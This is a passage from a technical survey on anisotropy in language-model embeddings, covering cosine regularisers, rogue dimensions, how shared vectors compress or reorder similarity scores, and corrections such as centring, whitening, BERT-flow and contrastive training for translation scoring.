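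Training with this cosine regulariser spread the embeddings around the origin and made their variance less concentrated in a few directions. It also improved translation as measured by BLEU, which scores a translation out of 100 by the word sequences it shares with a reference. English–German rose from 27.30 to 28.38 and German–English from 31.00 to 31.93. The English–German result nearly matched the 28.40 scored by a model with three times as many parameters trained without the regulariser. Adding the regulariser to that larger model raised its score by only 0.54, compared with 1.08 for the smaller one.

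The regulariser also lowered perplexity, roughly the number of words a language model is choosing between at each position. Perplexity fell by 0.8 to 2.0 points on the WikiText-2 test set, depending on the set-up. Such a penalty can also help by preventing a model from fitting its training data too closely, so these gains don't show that the cone had been hurting performance.

Zhang and colleagues proved that the regulariser can fail to fix the problem. The regulariser's term for an absent word depends only on the direction of the word's embedding, and its total effect is at most about 2γ/N, so it doesn't stop an embedding from growing without bound. If the average direction of the other words is exactly opposite to some uniformly negative direction, the regulariser even pushes the absent word in the same direction as the ordinary loss.

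Zhang and colleagues also derived a broader condition under which the best embedding stays among the uniformly negative directions. For γ = 1 and a vocabulary of 10,000, the average of G/Z over contexts must be below 0.9996, where Z is the softmax denominator and G is the same sum without the word in question. They consider this very likely in practice, and found that many low-frequency words met the condition in trained models. However, G/Z is 1 minus the word's probability, so the condition requires an average probability above about 0.0004. Because probabilities sum to 1, at most 2,500 of the 10,000 words can meet it at the same time. The proof shows that the regulariser doesn't guarantee against degeneration, but not that most words degenerate despite it.

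Zhang and colleagues' experiments are stronger evidence against the regulariser. When they reran the WikiText-2 comparison with every model on the same software version, the regulariser raised test perplexity from 65.39 to 65.54 before a final tuning stage and lowered it from 64.30 to 64.13 after it. Gao and colleagues had reported improvements of 0.8 before tuning and 1.7 after. On another dataset, a newer version of the software alone improved a baseline model by 1.24 points, so the software may account for part of the original gain. Zhang and colleagues didn't repeat the translation experiments.

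They proposed a different penalty, which draws two word embeddings together in proportion to the similarity of the contexts in which the words occur. An embedding can't move infinitely far from the others under this penalty, because that would make the loss infinite. The penalty beat the cosine regulariser in most of their comparisons, by up to 0.74 points of test perplexity, but they do not claim that it removes degeneration. Huang, Huang and colleagues, in *Improving Neural Language Generation with Spectrum Control*, instead set how the embedding table's variance decreases from one direction to the next, and report better language modelling and translation.

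### Anisotropy without rare words

Zhang and colleagues suspected that some intrinsic mechanism makes hidden states point the same way. In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) looked for it by testing models that should not be subject to the word-frequency effect. Some of these models read and write characters or bytes, so they have no long tail of rare words to push away. On Wikipedia text, all the tested models had clearly positive average cosines in at least one layer. The models that worked only with characters or bytes tended to be more anisotropic than those that predicted words or pieces of words.

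The effect also appeared outside text. In three speech models, every layer had an average cosine of at least 0.2, and several image models were anisotropic too. But one image Transformer, MiT, was isotropic, and another, ViT, was nearly so. Most image networks built on convolutions, which combine neighbouring patches of an image, were also isotropic. The results rule out rare words as the only cause, but the two Transformer exceptions are hard to reconcile with the word "inherent" in the title.

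Godey and colleagues then examined self-attention, the Transformer step in which each token's vector takes in information from other tokens. The layer computes a query and a key for every token. The dot product of one token's query with another's key, after a softmax, determines how much information the first token takes from the second. Attention is sharp when a token gets nearly all of this information from a few others.

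Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot added the same vector to every input of an untrained Transformer layer. At every strength of this shared vector, the outputs had a slightly higher average cosine similarity than the inputs, and a stronger vector made attention sharper. They had already reported this experiment in a more tentative 2023 paper, *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?*, which left open what happens during training. For their 2024 paper, they examined versions of BERT saved during training. The average query and the average key moved toward the same direction in the first layers and toward opposite directions in the last ones, while attention grew sharper.

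Godey and colleagues infer that the drift makes sharp attention possible by enlarging the dot products. But a query's dot product with the average key adds the same amount to every token's score, which doesn't change the softmax output. Only differences between keys can sharpen attention, so the alignment of the average query with the average key can't do so by itself. Godey and colleagues acknowledge that they have found correlations and haven't identified causes.

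The architecture appears to contribute to anisotropy. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026) reports that Pythia models, a family of Transformers with comparatively low anisotropy, are still significantly more anisotropic than state-space models, which process text without self-attention.

Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* that the embeddings of frequent tokens barely move once training has settled, while those of rare tokens keep moving. In generative models, the correlation between a token's log frequency and its average distance from its own centre was about −0.5. In two sizes of EuroBERT, a multilingual encoder, it was about −0.2 and 0.1.

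One theory is that vectors close to a centre lie on an almost flat patch of a curved surface. If they vary by a distance t along the patch, the surface curves away from flat by only about t². Updates to the network's weights in directions off the patch are then about t times as large as updates along it, or a tenth as large when t is 0.1. The network therefore learns mostly along the patch's few directions, and later updates reinforce those directions.

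Bernas and colleagues tested this on ten models. In the directions where a layer's vectors varied most early in training, the updates were often at least ten times as strong as in a comparison set of directions. Some of this is expected, because the update to a layer is a product that includes the layer's input vectors, so it tends to be large where they vary most. A second test, which removed directions from the updates, is more informative. Removing the directions of greatest variation usually made the remaining updates more even, while removing the comparison set hardly did. Both effects were weaker in the encoders, especially EuroBERT, and in late training.

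### From word embeddings to sentence vectors

Cosine scoring of translations compares an encoder's hidden states, pooled into one vector per sentence, rather than a generator's output embeddings. The explanation for generators still partly applies. Li and colleagues point out that BERT's training task, predicting masked tokens, uses the same softmax over word embeddings as predicting the next token. The pull and the push therefore also act in BERT, and in XLM-R, which has the same kind of task.

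The argument is less secure for sentences than for words. Li and colleagues note that this training never compares the hidden states of two contexts. It relates them only indirectly, when both move towards the embedding of a word that fits both. Li and colleagues study the word embeddings instead, arguing that words and contexts share one space and that a defect in one will show up in the other.

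The softmax itself gives a reason for doubt. In a training step, the hidden state moves in the direction of

w_y − Σ p(k) w_k

that is, towards the correct word's embedding and away from the average embedding, weighted by probability. If all the word embeddings contain the same vector c, which is what puts them in a cone, c drops out of this difference. The probabilities don't change either, because c adds the same amount to every dot product. A shared direction among the output embeddings therefore exerts no pull of its own on the hidden states.

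Degeneration of the output word vectors could still reach the hidden states through weight tying, which makes the same vectors the network's inputs. In an experiment by Godey and colleagues, an untrained layer carried a vector shared by all its inputs through to its outputs. But hidden states can be anisotropic without a shared input vector. In Ethayarajh's measurements, the average cosine was about 0 in ELMo's input layer but not in its later layers.

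The hidden states probably shape the word embeddings more than the reverse. Gao and colleagues prove that word embeddings drift into a cone when the hidden states already lie to one side of the origin, but their proofs assume this one-sidedness, which is the property that would raise the cosines between pooled sentence vectors. A direct test would train the same encoder with and without a penalty on its word embeddings, then compare the baseline similarities of its sentence vectors. Gao and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues tested their penalties on generators. Both groups measured word embeddings and perplexity, and Gao and colleagues also measured BLEU.

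Among sentence encoders, Gao and colleagues' theory applies most directly to those used without contrastive training, such as plain BERT or XLM-R. It applies less directly to encoders such as LaBSE and E5, because contrastive training directly reshapes their sentence vectors after pretraining. E5's cosines fall in a narrow range, but its model card traces this to a setting in contrastive training, so it is weak evidence of degeneration in Gao and colleagues' sense.

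## Compressed scores and wrong rankings are different faults

When baseline similarity is high, cosines fall in a narrow band near the top of the scale. This compression makes a cosine hard to interpret, but it doesn't necessarily change which of two translations scores higher. A wrong ranking is more serious because rescaling the scores can't fix it. Algebra shows when a direction shared by all the vectors only compresses the scores and when it also changes their order.

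### What a shared vector does to the cosine

Suppose every sentence vector is the sum of a common vector, the same for all sentences, and an individual part at right angles to it. Let M be the squared length of the common vector and S the squared length of each individual part. The dot product of two sentence vectors is then M + S·c, where c is the cosine between their individual parts. Each vector has a squared length of M + S, so

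cos(u, v) = (M + S·c) / (M + S)

If M = 9 and S = 1, two translations of one sentence with c = 0.9 and c = 0.6 have cosines of 9.9/10 = 0.99 and 9.6/10 = 0.96 with the source. The gap shrinks tenfold, from 0.3 to 0.03, but the better translation still ranks first.

Unrelated sentences have a c of about 0, so their cosine is M/(M + S). This is the baseline similarity b, and the formula becomes

cos(u, v) = b + (1 − b)·c

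Herman (2026), in *Closed Forms and Synthetic Twins*, derives the same identity for search engines and concludes that a shared component can't change an exact ranking, because it only multiplies every gap between scores by 1 − b. With Parupudi's baselines, a gap of 0.3 would become about 0.09 for Multilingual E5 and 0.001 for GPT-2.

The source and target languages may have different common vectors. If the individual parts are at right angles to both, M in the numerator becomes the dot product of the two common vectors. This product is the same for every translation into the target language, so it does not change the ranking here either.

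The cosine is a linear function of c, so compression of this kind also does not change Pearson's correlation with human scores. If Multilingual E5's vectors fitted this model exactly, removing the common vector would not improve the near-zero correlations that Barančíková and Bojar found.

### When the individual parts differ in length

The order is safe only if all the individual parts have the same length. If the source's individual part has squared length S₁ and the translation's has S₂, the cosine is

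cos(u, v) = (M + √(S₁·S₂)·c) / √((M + S₁)(M + S₂))

Suppose M = 9 and S₁ = 1, as before. A good translation with c = 0.9 and S₂ = 2.25 scores (9 + 1.5 × 0.9)/√(10 × 11.25), or about 0.976. A bad translation with c = 0.8 and S₂ = 1 scores 9.8/10 = 0.980. The bad translation scores higher, although its individual part points further from the source's.

The good translation scores lower because its vector is 26.6 degrees from the common vector, while the source and the bad translation are both 18.4 degrees from it. Even if the good translation's individual part pointed in exactly the same direction as the source's, this 8-degree difference would limit its cosine with the source to 0.990. It would need a c above 0.93 to score higher than the bad translation.

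The size of the common vector also matters. With M = 0 the two scores are 0.9 and 0.8, in the right order. The order reverses once M passes about 2.8, which corresponds to a baseline similarity of 0.74 for sentences with S = 1. A high baseline therefore makes the ranking more sensitive to differences in length, but it doesn't change the order when the lengths are equal.

The length of the individual part depends partly on the number of tokens. In Mitra and Kumar's model of pooling, S is inversely proportional to the token count, so S₂ = 2.25 would mean a translation with fewer than half as many tokens as the source. Good translations are rarely that short. A translation with a fifth fewer tokens than its source would have S₂ = 1.25 and would need a c of only 0.82 to beat the bad translation's 0.8. Ordinary differences in token count should therefore mostly reorder translations that were already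 close. This assumes that c reflects quality and that the length of the individual part is unrelated to quality.

### Why rescaling leaves AUC unchanged

AUC is the share of comparisons between an acceptable and an unacceptable translation in which the acceptable one scores higher, with a tie counting as half. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) uses this pairwise form to prove that rescaling scores with a strictly increasing function g doesn't change the AUC. Since g(x) > g(y) exactly when x > y, and g(x) = g(y) exactly when x = y, every comparison has the same outcome after rescaling.

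The example with cosines of 0.91, 0.88 and 0.86 for acceptable translations and 0.89 and 0.80 for unacceptable ones had an AUC of 0.67. Replacing each score s with 0.9 + 0.1s gives 0.991, 0.988 and 0.986 for the acceptable translations and 0.989 and 0.980 for the unacceptable ones. The acceptable translation still scores higher in four of the six pairs, so the AUC is still 0.67.

The function must be strictly increasing, because a function with flat steps can create ties. For example, rounding the compressed scores to two decimals turns all three acceptable scores and one of the unacceptable scores into 0.99. Three comparisons are now ties and the other three are wins, so the AUC becomes 4.5/6 = 0.75. The AUC rises even though rounding only removes information from the scores.

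*proxymate* (2026) extends the proof to Spearman's and Kendall's correlations and concludes that a score with a low AUC needs to be replaced, because no strictly increasing adjustment will raise its AUC. AUC does not measure whether a score's values are usable without adjustment, so *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) describes it as a measure of potential predictive ability.

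The proof also requires every score to be rescaled by the same function. *When, Not How Much* (2026), a study of forecasting models, points out that a pooled ranking can change when each group of scores has its own rescaling. Different language pairs could easily form such groups. Suppose acceptable translations into German score 0.92 and 0.90 and unacceptable ones 0.86 and 0.84, while acceptable translations into Swahili score 0.80 and 0.78 and unacceptable ones 0.70 and 0.68. The AUC is 1 within each language but 0.75 when all eight translations are pooled, because the unacceptable German translations score higher than the acceptable Swahili ones.

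*Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) reports simulations of this effect in which each class of items is rescaled by its own increasing function. A version of AUC that allows for the separate scales exceeded the pooled AUC by 0.072 on average. A low AUC over many language pairs can therefore come from compression that differs between languages, even if the encoder ranks the translations in each language well.

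### Thresholds and comparisons between encoders

Compression is most clearly a problem when someone applies a fixed threshold. With M = 9 and S = 1, even two sentences whose individual parts point in opposite directions have a cosine of (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8, so a filter at Skórski's threshold of 0.80 would keep every pair.

*What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* measures how far this happens in practice. It compares six encoders on 1,379 English sentence pairs with human similarity ratings, which Tacheny rescaled to run from 0 to 1. People rated 24.5% of the pairs at 0.8 or higher. The table shows four of the encoders. The last column gives the share of pairs with a cosine of at least 0.8 that people also rated at 0.8 or higher.

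| Encoder | Spearman correlation with ratings | Pairs with cosine ≥ 0.8 | Of those, rated ≥ 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base | 0.813 | 17.5% | 73.4% |
| BGE-base | 0.859 | 41.8% | 52.3% |
| E5-base | 0.864 | 82.6% | 29.6% |
| GTE-base | 0.854 | 84.5% | 29.0% |

E5-base ranks the pairs slightly better than all-mpnet-base does, but its high scores correspond to much lower human ratings. Pairs that E5-base or GTE-base gave a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of about 0.2, compared with at least 0.70 for pairs that all-mpnet-base scored near 0.8. Someone who switched from all-mpnet-base to E5-base and kept the old threshold would accept nearly five times as many pairs.

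*G-IdiomAlign* (2026) compares two encoders on 18,785 pairs of matching idioms from different languages. Their scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.784, so the encoders ranked the pairs in largely the same order. But the same threshold kept substantially different numbers of pairs.

Encoders can disagree on ranking as well as scale. Tacheny compared how two encoders ordered the same two sentence pairs and found opposite orders in 8.0% to 14.8% of comparisons, depending on the encoders. Increasing functions fitted to human ratings can bring the encoders' values together, but they can't remove these conflicts.

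Compression also makes small errors in the scores matter more. If the gaps have shrunk by a factor of 1 − b, an error of ε in the cosine is equivalent to an error of ε/(1 − b) in c. At a baseline of b = 0.9, an error of 0.01 is as harmful as an error of 0.1 would be without the common vector.

Herman demonstrated the effect on artificial data by strengthening the shared component and leaving everything else unchanged. The exact ranking stayed identical, but a fast approximate search, which compares simplified codes instead of the full vectors, found a smaller share of the true best matches. Its recall fell from 0.897 to 0.763. Computing the exact cosine for each translation avoids most of this loss, but searching millions of sentences for translations may not.

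### Rogue dimensions

A common vector could be spread over all the coordinates or concentrated in a few. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that in several language models it is concentrated. They used the fact that the cosine is a sum over coordinates:

cos(u, v) = Σ uᵢ·vᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Each term is one coordinate's contribution. Timkey and van Schijndel averaged these contributions over 500,000 random token pairs from English Wikipedia, for every layer of BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa (a retrained version of BERT) and XLNet (a related model that learns to predict tokens in varying orders). All four models use vectors with 768 coordinates, so an even split would give each coordinate about 0.13% of the total.

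In XLNet, a single coordinate contributed 99.0% of the average cosine of 0.887 in layer 10, and 99.6% of the average of 0.981 in layer 11. Timkey and van Schijndel called such dominant coordinates rogue dimensions. In XLNet's last layer, the dominant coordinate had a mean of 180, while the others averaged −0.084 with a standard deviation of 0.77. In the older word vectors Word2Vec and GloVe, no coordinate contributed more than about 11% of a much lower average cosine.

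A rogue dimension can cause either fault, depending on whether its value varies. Suppose the source is (10, 3, 0), where the first coordinate is rogue and the other two carry the meaning. If a good translation is also (10, 3, 0) and a bad one is (10, 0, 3), their cosines with the source are 1 and 0.917. The constant 10 has compressed the gap from 1 to 0.083, but the order is right. If the good translation were instead (3, 3, 0), its cosine would fall to 0.88, and the bad translation would rank higher.

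To test whether the rogue dimensions also caused the differences between cosines, Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the coordinates that contributed most and recomputed the cosines of the same token pairs. They then squared the correlation between the old and new cosines to get r², the share of the variation in the original cosines that the remaining coordinates can explain.

| Model and layer | Top coordinate's share of the average cosine | r² without the top coordinate | r² without the top three |
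|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, layer 11 | 88.4% | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 97.3% | 0.028 | 0.024 |
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 27.5% | 0.967 | 0.352 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 76.3% | 0.819 | 0.232 |

In layer 11 of BERT, one coordinate almost entirely decided which tokens looked similar, since the other 767 explained less than 5% of the variation. In layer 11 of GPT-2, deleting the top coordinate had little effect, but two more coordinates contributed almost as much to the average cosine, and deleting all three lowered r² to 0.352. GPT-2's last layer shows that one fault can occur without the other. One coordinate supplied 76% of the average cosine there, yet the cosines computed without it still followed the originals closely.

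A low r² means that the ranking depends on a few coordinates, but those coordinates might be important. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this by setting one coordinate at a time to zero and measuring how much the model's word predictions changed. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the coordinates that dominated the cosine had almost no effect on the predictions. The mismatch was smaller in BERT.

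The rogue dimensions responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of first-position tokens had an average cosine above 0.99, compared with 0.623 for tokens elsewhere. If such effects remain after pooling, a translation's score could depend on how well its punctuation matches the source's.

The most direct evidence that rogue dimensions distort rankings comes from standardisation, which replaces each coordinate x by

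z = (x − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are that coordinate's mean and standard deviation over a corpus. Every coordinate then has a mean of 0 and the same variance. Timkey and van Schijndel compared cosines with human similarity ratings for 4,577 pairs of English words, using vectors averaged over many sentences. Standardisation raised the Spearman correlation in nearly every layer of all four models, the exception being BERT's early layers. After it, the late layers matched the ratings as well as the middle ones or better, so the information about meaning had been there all along.

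Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation also helped in most cases. A common vector compresses the scores without changing their order unless the individual parts of the vectors differ, for example in length. This gain therefore suggests that the individual parts of real vectors often do differ. Subtracting the mean did little in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three coordinates have such high variance that they still determined the ranking after centring.

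Newer models have rogue dimensions too. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports them in every Transformer it covers, with a few coordinates 10 to 100 times larger than the median.

### Which encoders have which fault

Timkey and van Schijndel worked with single words, but Parupudi tested sentence vectors, checking whether any of eighteen alternatives to cosine agreed better with human labels across his nineteen encoders. The best alternatives limit the influence of large coordinates, for instance by comparing their rank order instead of their values. If they beat cosine, a few coordinates are probably distorting its ranking.

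In nine of the 19 encoders, a single coordinate held more than 1% of the variance. The best alternative beat cosine by an average of 0.055 in Spearman correlation on these nine, but by only 0.001 on the other ten. The gain had a correlation of 0.95 with the top coordinate's share of variance (0.91 without GPT-2, an extreme case) and 0.69 with baseline similarity. Concentrated variance is therefore a better sign of a distorted ranking than high baseline similarity.

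Multilingual E5 compresses its scores, while a few dominant coordinates worsen Qwen2.5-7B's rankings. E5 has the higher baseline, but Qwen has far more of its variance in one coordinate. Switching from cosine to the best alternative gained 0.067 for Qwen and almost nothing for E5.

That doesn't mean E5 ranks translations well. The alternative measures use the same vectors as cosine, so if the vectors don't record the difference between a good and a bad translation, all the measures will miss it. Parupudi also did not test matching across languages.

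### When the scale of a coordinate is arbitrary

Rogue dimensions matter because cosine gives more weight to coordinates with larger values. In some models, the size of those values is an accident of training. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, proved this for linear recommender models, which assign a vector to each user and item and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors.

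Suppose two items have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a user has (3, 1). The predictions are 4 and 2, and the cosine between the items is 0. If we multiply the first coordinate of every item by 3 and divide the first coordinate of every user by 3, the items become (3, 1) and (3, −1), and the user becomes (1, 1). The predictions are still 4 and 2, but the cosine is now 0.8. Multiplying the second coordinate of the original items by 3 instead gives (1, 3) and (1, −3), with a cosine of −0.8.

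Whether a model has this freedom depends on the penalty its training uses to keep the numbers small. Steck and colleagues compared two common choices. A penalty on the product of the user and item tables doesn't fix the scale, because stretching one table and shrinking the other leaves the product unchanged. In the extreme case of a model with as many dimensions as items, one permitted scaling makes the cosine between any two different items exactly 0. A separate penalty on each table fixes the scale, so the cosines are unique, but whether they are the best measure of similarity is still an open question.

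They also simulated 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 items in five groups, and trained a model with 50 dimensions. Three reasonable scalings of the same trained model produced very different similarities between the items. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) extends the point from stretching single coordinates to any invertible linear change of the space, which preserves the information in the vectors but can change their cosines.

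Steck and colleagues expect similar or larger problems in deep networks, but their proofs cover only linear models. Whether sentence encoders have these problems depends largely on how they are trained. LaBSE and E5 use one network for both sentences of a pair, so stretching a coordinate would affect both vectors and change the scores used in the contrastive loss. The loss therefore constrains the scale of each coordinate.

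Training constrains the hidden states of plain language models less, because it uses them only through their dot products with the output embeddings. Stretching a coordinate of the hidden states and shrinking the same coordinate of the output embeddings by the same factor therefore leaves every word's probability unchanged. Weight tying complicates this, since the rescaling then also changes the input embeddings. But the loss still never compares two hidden states directly, which may help explain how a coordinate can dominate the cosine in GPT-2 or XLNet while hardly affecting the predictions.

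Standardisation removes this ambiguity. Tripling a coordinate also triples its standard deviation, so dividing by the standard deviation gives the same result as before. Every stretched version of a model therefore has the same standardised cosines. But equal variance is only one possible choice of scale, and it gives a coordinate that records punctuation as much weight as one that separates correct translations from wrong ones.

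## Corrections to the embedding space and to the score

Besides standardisation, researchers have tried many corrections that change the vectors, how the encoder learns, or the formula that compares two vectors. A correction can improve a ranking of translations only if it changes the order of the scores, and most of these corrections cannot add information that the vectors lack.

### Subtracting the mean

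Centring subtracts the average embedding μ of a collection of sentences from every embedding x:

x̃ = x − μ

Centring removes the common vector, so the baseline similarity falls to about 0. It can therefore correct the wrong ranking that a common vector causes when the embeddings' individual parts differ in length. It can't correct a rogue dimension whose value varies widely from sentence to sentence.

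Comparing translations requires subtracting a separate average embedding for each language. Suppose equal numbers of English and Czech sentences have average embeddings of (3, 1) and (3, −1). Subtracting the overall average, (3, 0), leaves the English embeddings averaging (0, 1) and the Czech ones (0, −1). These opposite offsets lower the cosine similarity between English and Czech sentences.

Real encoders have such differences. Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models*, plotted XLM-R's sentence vectors and found the Arabic and English ones in almost separate regions. In a multilingual Sentence-BERT model, essentially XLM-R with further training on translations, the baseline similarity was 0.17 among English sentences and 0.59 among Swahili ones.

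### Removing the strongest directions

Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, found that centring was not enough for older word vectors such as Word2Vec and GloVe. Even after they subtracted the average, much of the length of most vectors lay in about 8 of the 300 dimensions. They therefore also removed the D principal components with the most variance, u₁ to u_D:

x′ = x̃ − Σ (u_i · x̃) u_i

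Each dot product measures how far the centred vector extends along one component, and the subtraction removes that part. Mu and Viswanath suggest setting D to about a hundredth of the number of dimensions, which would be 7 or 8 for a vector of 768 numbers. This removes the strongest directions, whereas dimensionality reduction usually discards the weakest. Removing them makes sense because the top two components largely reflected how frequent a word was, which has little to do with its meaning.

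Removing a rogue coordinate can change the order of scores. In the earlier example, a bad translation at (10, 0, 3) outranked a good one at (3, 3, 0) for the source (10, 3, 0). Removing the first coordinate leaves (3, 0) for the source, (3, 0) for the good translation and (0, 3) for the bad one, so the cosines become 1 for the good translation and 0 for the bad one. If the first coordinate had contained information about meaning, removing it would have discarded information the score needs.

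Mu and Viswanath tested removal on similarity between words and between English sentences. When they averaged word vectors into sentence vectors, removal improved agreement with human similarity ratings by an average of 4% over 21 datasets. They describe the gains for single words as consistent, but results were worse in one of their 14 comparisons.

### Whitening

Su, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Whitening Sentence Representations for Better Semantics and Faster Retrieval*, keep the strong directions but shrink them. They factor the covariance matrix as Σ = UΛUᵀ, where the columns of U are the principal directions and Λ holds the variance along each. They then transform every embedding, written as a row:

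x̃ = (x − μ) U Λ^(−1/2)

Whitening centres the embedding, rotates it so that its coordinates follow the principal directions, and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. Standardisation skips the rotation, so it leaves any correlations between the original coordinates in place. Whitening removes them, so for the sentences used to compute the averages and variances, the covariance matrix becomes the identity matrix and the IsoScore is 1.

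Whitening can change the order of scores for better or worse, because it stretches some directions more than others. A direction with almost no variance gets as much weight as the strongest one, even if it holds mostly noise. Su and colleagues also tried keeping only the strongest directions after whitening, which limits this problem. For BERT, keeping 256 of the 768 directions worked about as well as keeping all of them. The formula also needs more than 768 sentences, because with 768 or fewer, at least one of the variances is 0 and the division fails.

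On STS-B, a standard English similarity benchmark, whitening raised BERT's Spearman correlation with human ratings from 0.590 to 0.682 when Su and colleagues computed μ and Σ from other text, and to 0.713 when they used the benchmark's own sentences without the ratings. Whitening also raised scores on five other similarity datasets. On a seventh, SICK-R, it lowered the score from 0.638 to 0.636 with the other text and to 0.606 with the dataset's own sentences.

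*Addressing Token Uniformity in Transformers via Singular Value Transformation* (2022) suggests a reason to be cautious about whitening, which made BERT's features almost perfectly uncorrelated but didn't preserve which sentences were close neighbours in the original space. A method that shrinks the strong directions without equalising them preserved the neighbourhoods better.

### A learned map

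Whitening can stretch and rotate the space but cannot bend it. Li and colleagues proposed a more flexible correction, BERT-flow, which trains a small neural network to map BERT's sentence vectors onto a standard Gaussian distribution, a round cloud centred on the origin. The encoder itself does not change. If f maps points z of the Gaussian to embeddings u, training maximises the average over all sentences of

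log p_Z(f⁻¹(u)) + log |det ∂f⁻¹(u)/∂u|

The first term is large when the embeddings land where the Gaussian is dense, near the origin. Maximising it alone would squeeze every embedding into one point. The second term measures how much the map expands or contracts space around u, and penalises that collapse.

The map has to be invertible, so Li and colleagues build it from simple invertible layers. The main type of layer splits a vector into two parts, x₁ and x₂, and outputs y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = x₂ + g(x₁), where g is a neural network. Subtracting g(y₁) from y₂ recovers x₂, however complicated g is. The correction therefore loses no information, but it can change the angles between vectors and so the order of the scores.

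Li and colleagues compared several corrections to the vectors from BERT's last layer on STS-B:

| Correction | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| None | 0.473 |
| Removing the top direction | 0.518 |
| Standardisation | 0.555 |
| Removing the top 10 directions | 0.604 |
| Standardisation, then removing the top 6 | 0.635 |
| BERT-flow | 0.656 |

They chose the number of directions to remove by checking which worked best on separate rated pairs, so someone without ratings might do worse. Averaging two of BERT's layers, instead of using only the last, raised the uncorrected score to 0.590, almost as much as removing ten directions did. With that pooling, BERT-flow reached 0.707, slightly below the 0.713 that Su and colleagues got from whitening, so BERT-flow's trained network had no clear advantage over whitening's fixed formula.

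BERT-flow's performance also depends on the sentences it is trained on. After training on other text, it scored 0.586 on STS-B, slightly below the 0.590 scored without the correction. *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024) reports that BERT-flow can also do worse than plain BERT when sentences are compared by Euclidean distance instead of cosine.

BERT-flow can do more than rescale scores. One test used only the cosine between a question and a candidate sentence to judge whether the sentence answers the question. BERT-flow raised the AUC from 0.703 to 0.762 for a version of BERT that had already received sentence-level training, an improvement that rescaling alone could not have produced.

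### Contrastive training

Contrastive training changes the encoder, so it can add distinctions that the original vectors lack. Gao, Yao and Chen (2021), in *SimCSE*, encode the same sentence twice. Each time, the network randomly switches off about 10% of its internal values, a standard training technique called dropout, so the two embeddings h and h⁺ differ slightly. The loss for sentence i in a batch is

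−log [ exp(cos(h_i, h_i⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(cos(h_i, h_j⁺)/τ) ]

where the sum runs over the second embeddings of all sentences in the batch.

The temperature τ helps explain why contrastive encoders can still have high baselines. At τ = 0.01, a difference of 0.1 between two cosines makes one exponential in the loss about 22,000 times the other, so the loss can be close to 0 even if all the cosines lie in a narrow band. According to E5's model card, the model's cosines fall in a narrow range because of its low temperature.

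Gao, Yao and Chen use two measures to explain the results, both better when lower. Alignment is the average squared distance between the embeddings of matching texts. Uniformity is

log E[ exp(−2‖x − y‖²) ]

where E is the average over random pairs of embeddings x and y. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2cos(x, y), so both measures depend only on cosines. If every random pair had a cosine of 0.9, uniformity would be −0.4, and if every pair had a cosine of 0 it would be −4.

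BERT's original vectors have good alignment but poor uniformity. Whitening and BERT-flow greatly improve uniformity but worsen alignment, because they spread the vectors out without keeping those of matching texts close together. SimCSE improves uniformity and keeps alignment steady. Over seven English similarity datasets, the average Spearman correlation was 0.567 for BERT, 0.663 with whitening, 0.666 with BERT-flow and 0.763 with SimCSE.

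A second version of SimCSE learned from pairs of sentences in which the first implies the second, with a contradicting sentence for each pair as an extra example to push away. It reached a correlation of 0.816. Adding the contradicting sentences raised the correlation on a development set from 0.849 to 0.862. An encoder for scoring translations could similarly learn to push away flawed translations of the same source, which LaBSE's basic training does not do.

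### Corrections to multilingual encoders

Hämmerl and colleagues tested corrections across languages, which brings their work closer to translation. In one task, they used cosine to find a sentence's English translation among 1,000 candidates, for 36 languages. In another, they compared cosines with human similarity ratings for pairs of sentences in different languages. The table shows average retrieval accuracy from the first task and the Pearson correlation for Arabic–English pairs from the second.

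| Encoder and correction | Baseline similarity | Translation found | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R | 0.92 | 50.4% | 0.114 |
| XLM-R, 18 large coordinates set to 0 | 0.47 | 60.1% | not tested |
| XLM-R, whitened | 0.00 | 70.0% | 0.355 |
| Multilingual BERT | 0.73 | 37.5% | 0.200 |
| Multilingual BERT, whitened | 0.00 | 45.1% | 0.208 |
| Multilingual Sentence-BERT | 0.35 | 85.2% | 0.772 |
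| Multilingual Sentence-BERT, whitened | 0.00 | 87.4% | 0.745 |

Coordinate 588 alone contributed 0.77 of XLM-R's baseline of 0.92. Setting it to 0 separated the best candidate much more clearly from the others, but accuracy rose only from 50.4% to 53.0%, since the coordinate had mostly compressed the scores. Removing the other large coordinates as well helped more, and whitening helped most. Grouping the sentences into clusters and removing the top 12 directions from each did about as well as whitening.

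Whitening brought the baseline to 0 in every encoder, but multilingual BERT still found fewer than half of the translations. Hämmerl and colleagues suspect that multilingual BERT's vectors for different languages are misaligned in more complex ways. Their plots of XLM-R support this, since the Bengali and English vectors form clouds of different shapes even though the sentences are translations of each other.

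For multilingual Sentence-BERT, whitening improved retrieval slightly but lowered the correlation with human ratings in all four language sets that Hämmerl and colleagues tested. Scoring translations is more like predicting those ratings than like retrieval, because the candidates all resemble the source and differ only in how closely. But the ratings cover only meaning, not fluency.

### Rank-based and L1 similarity

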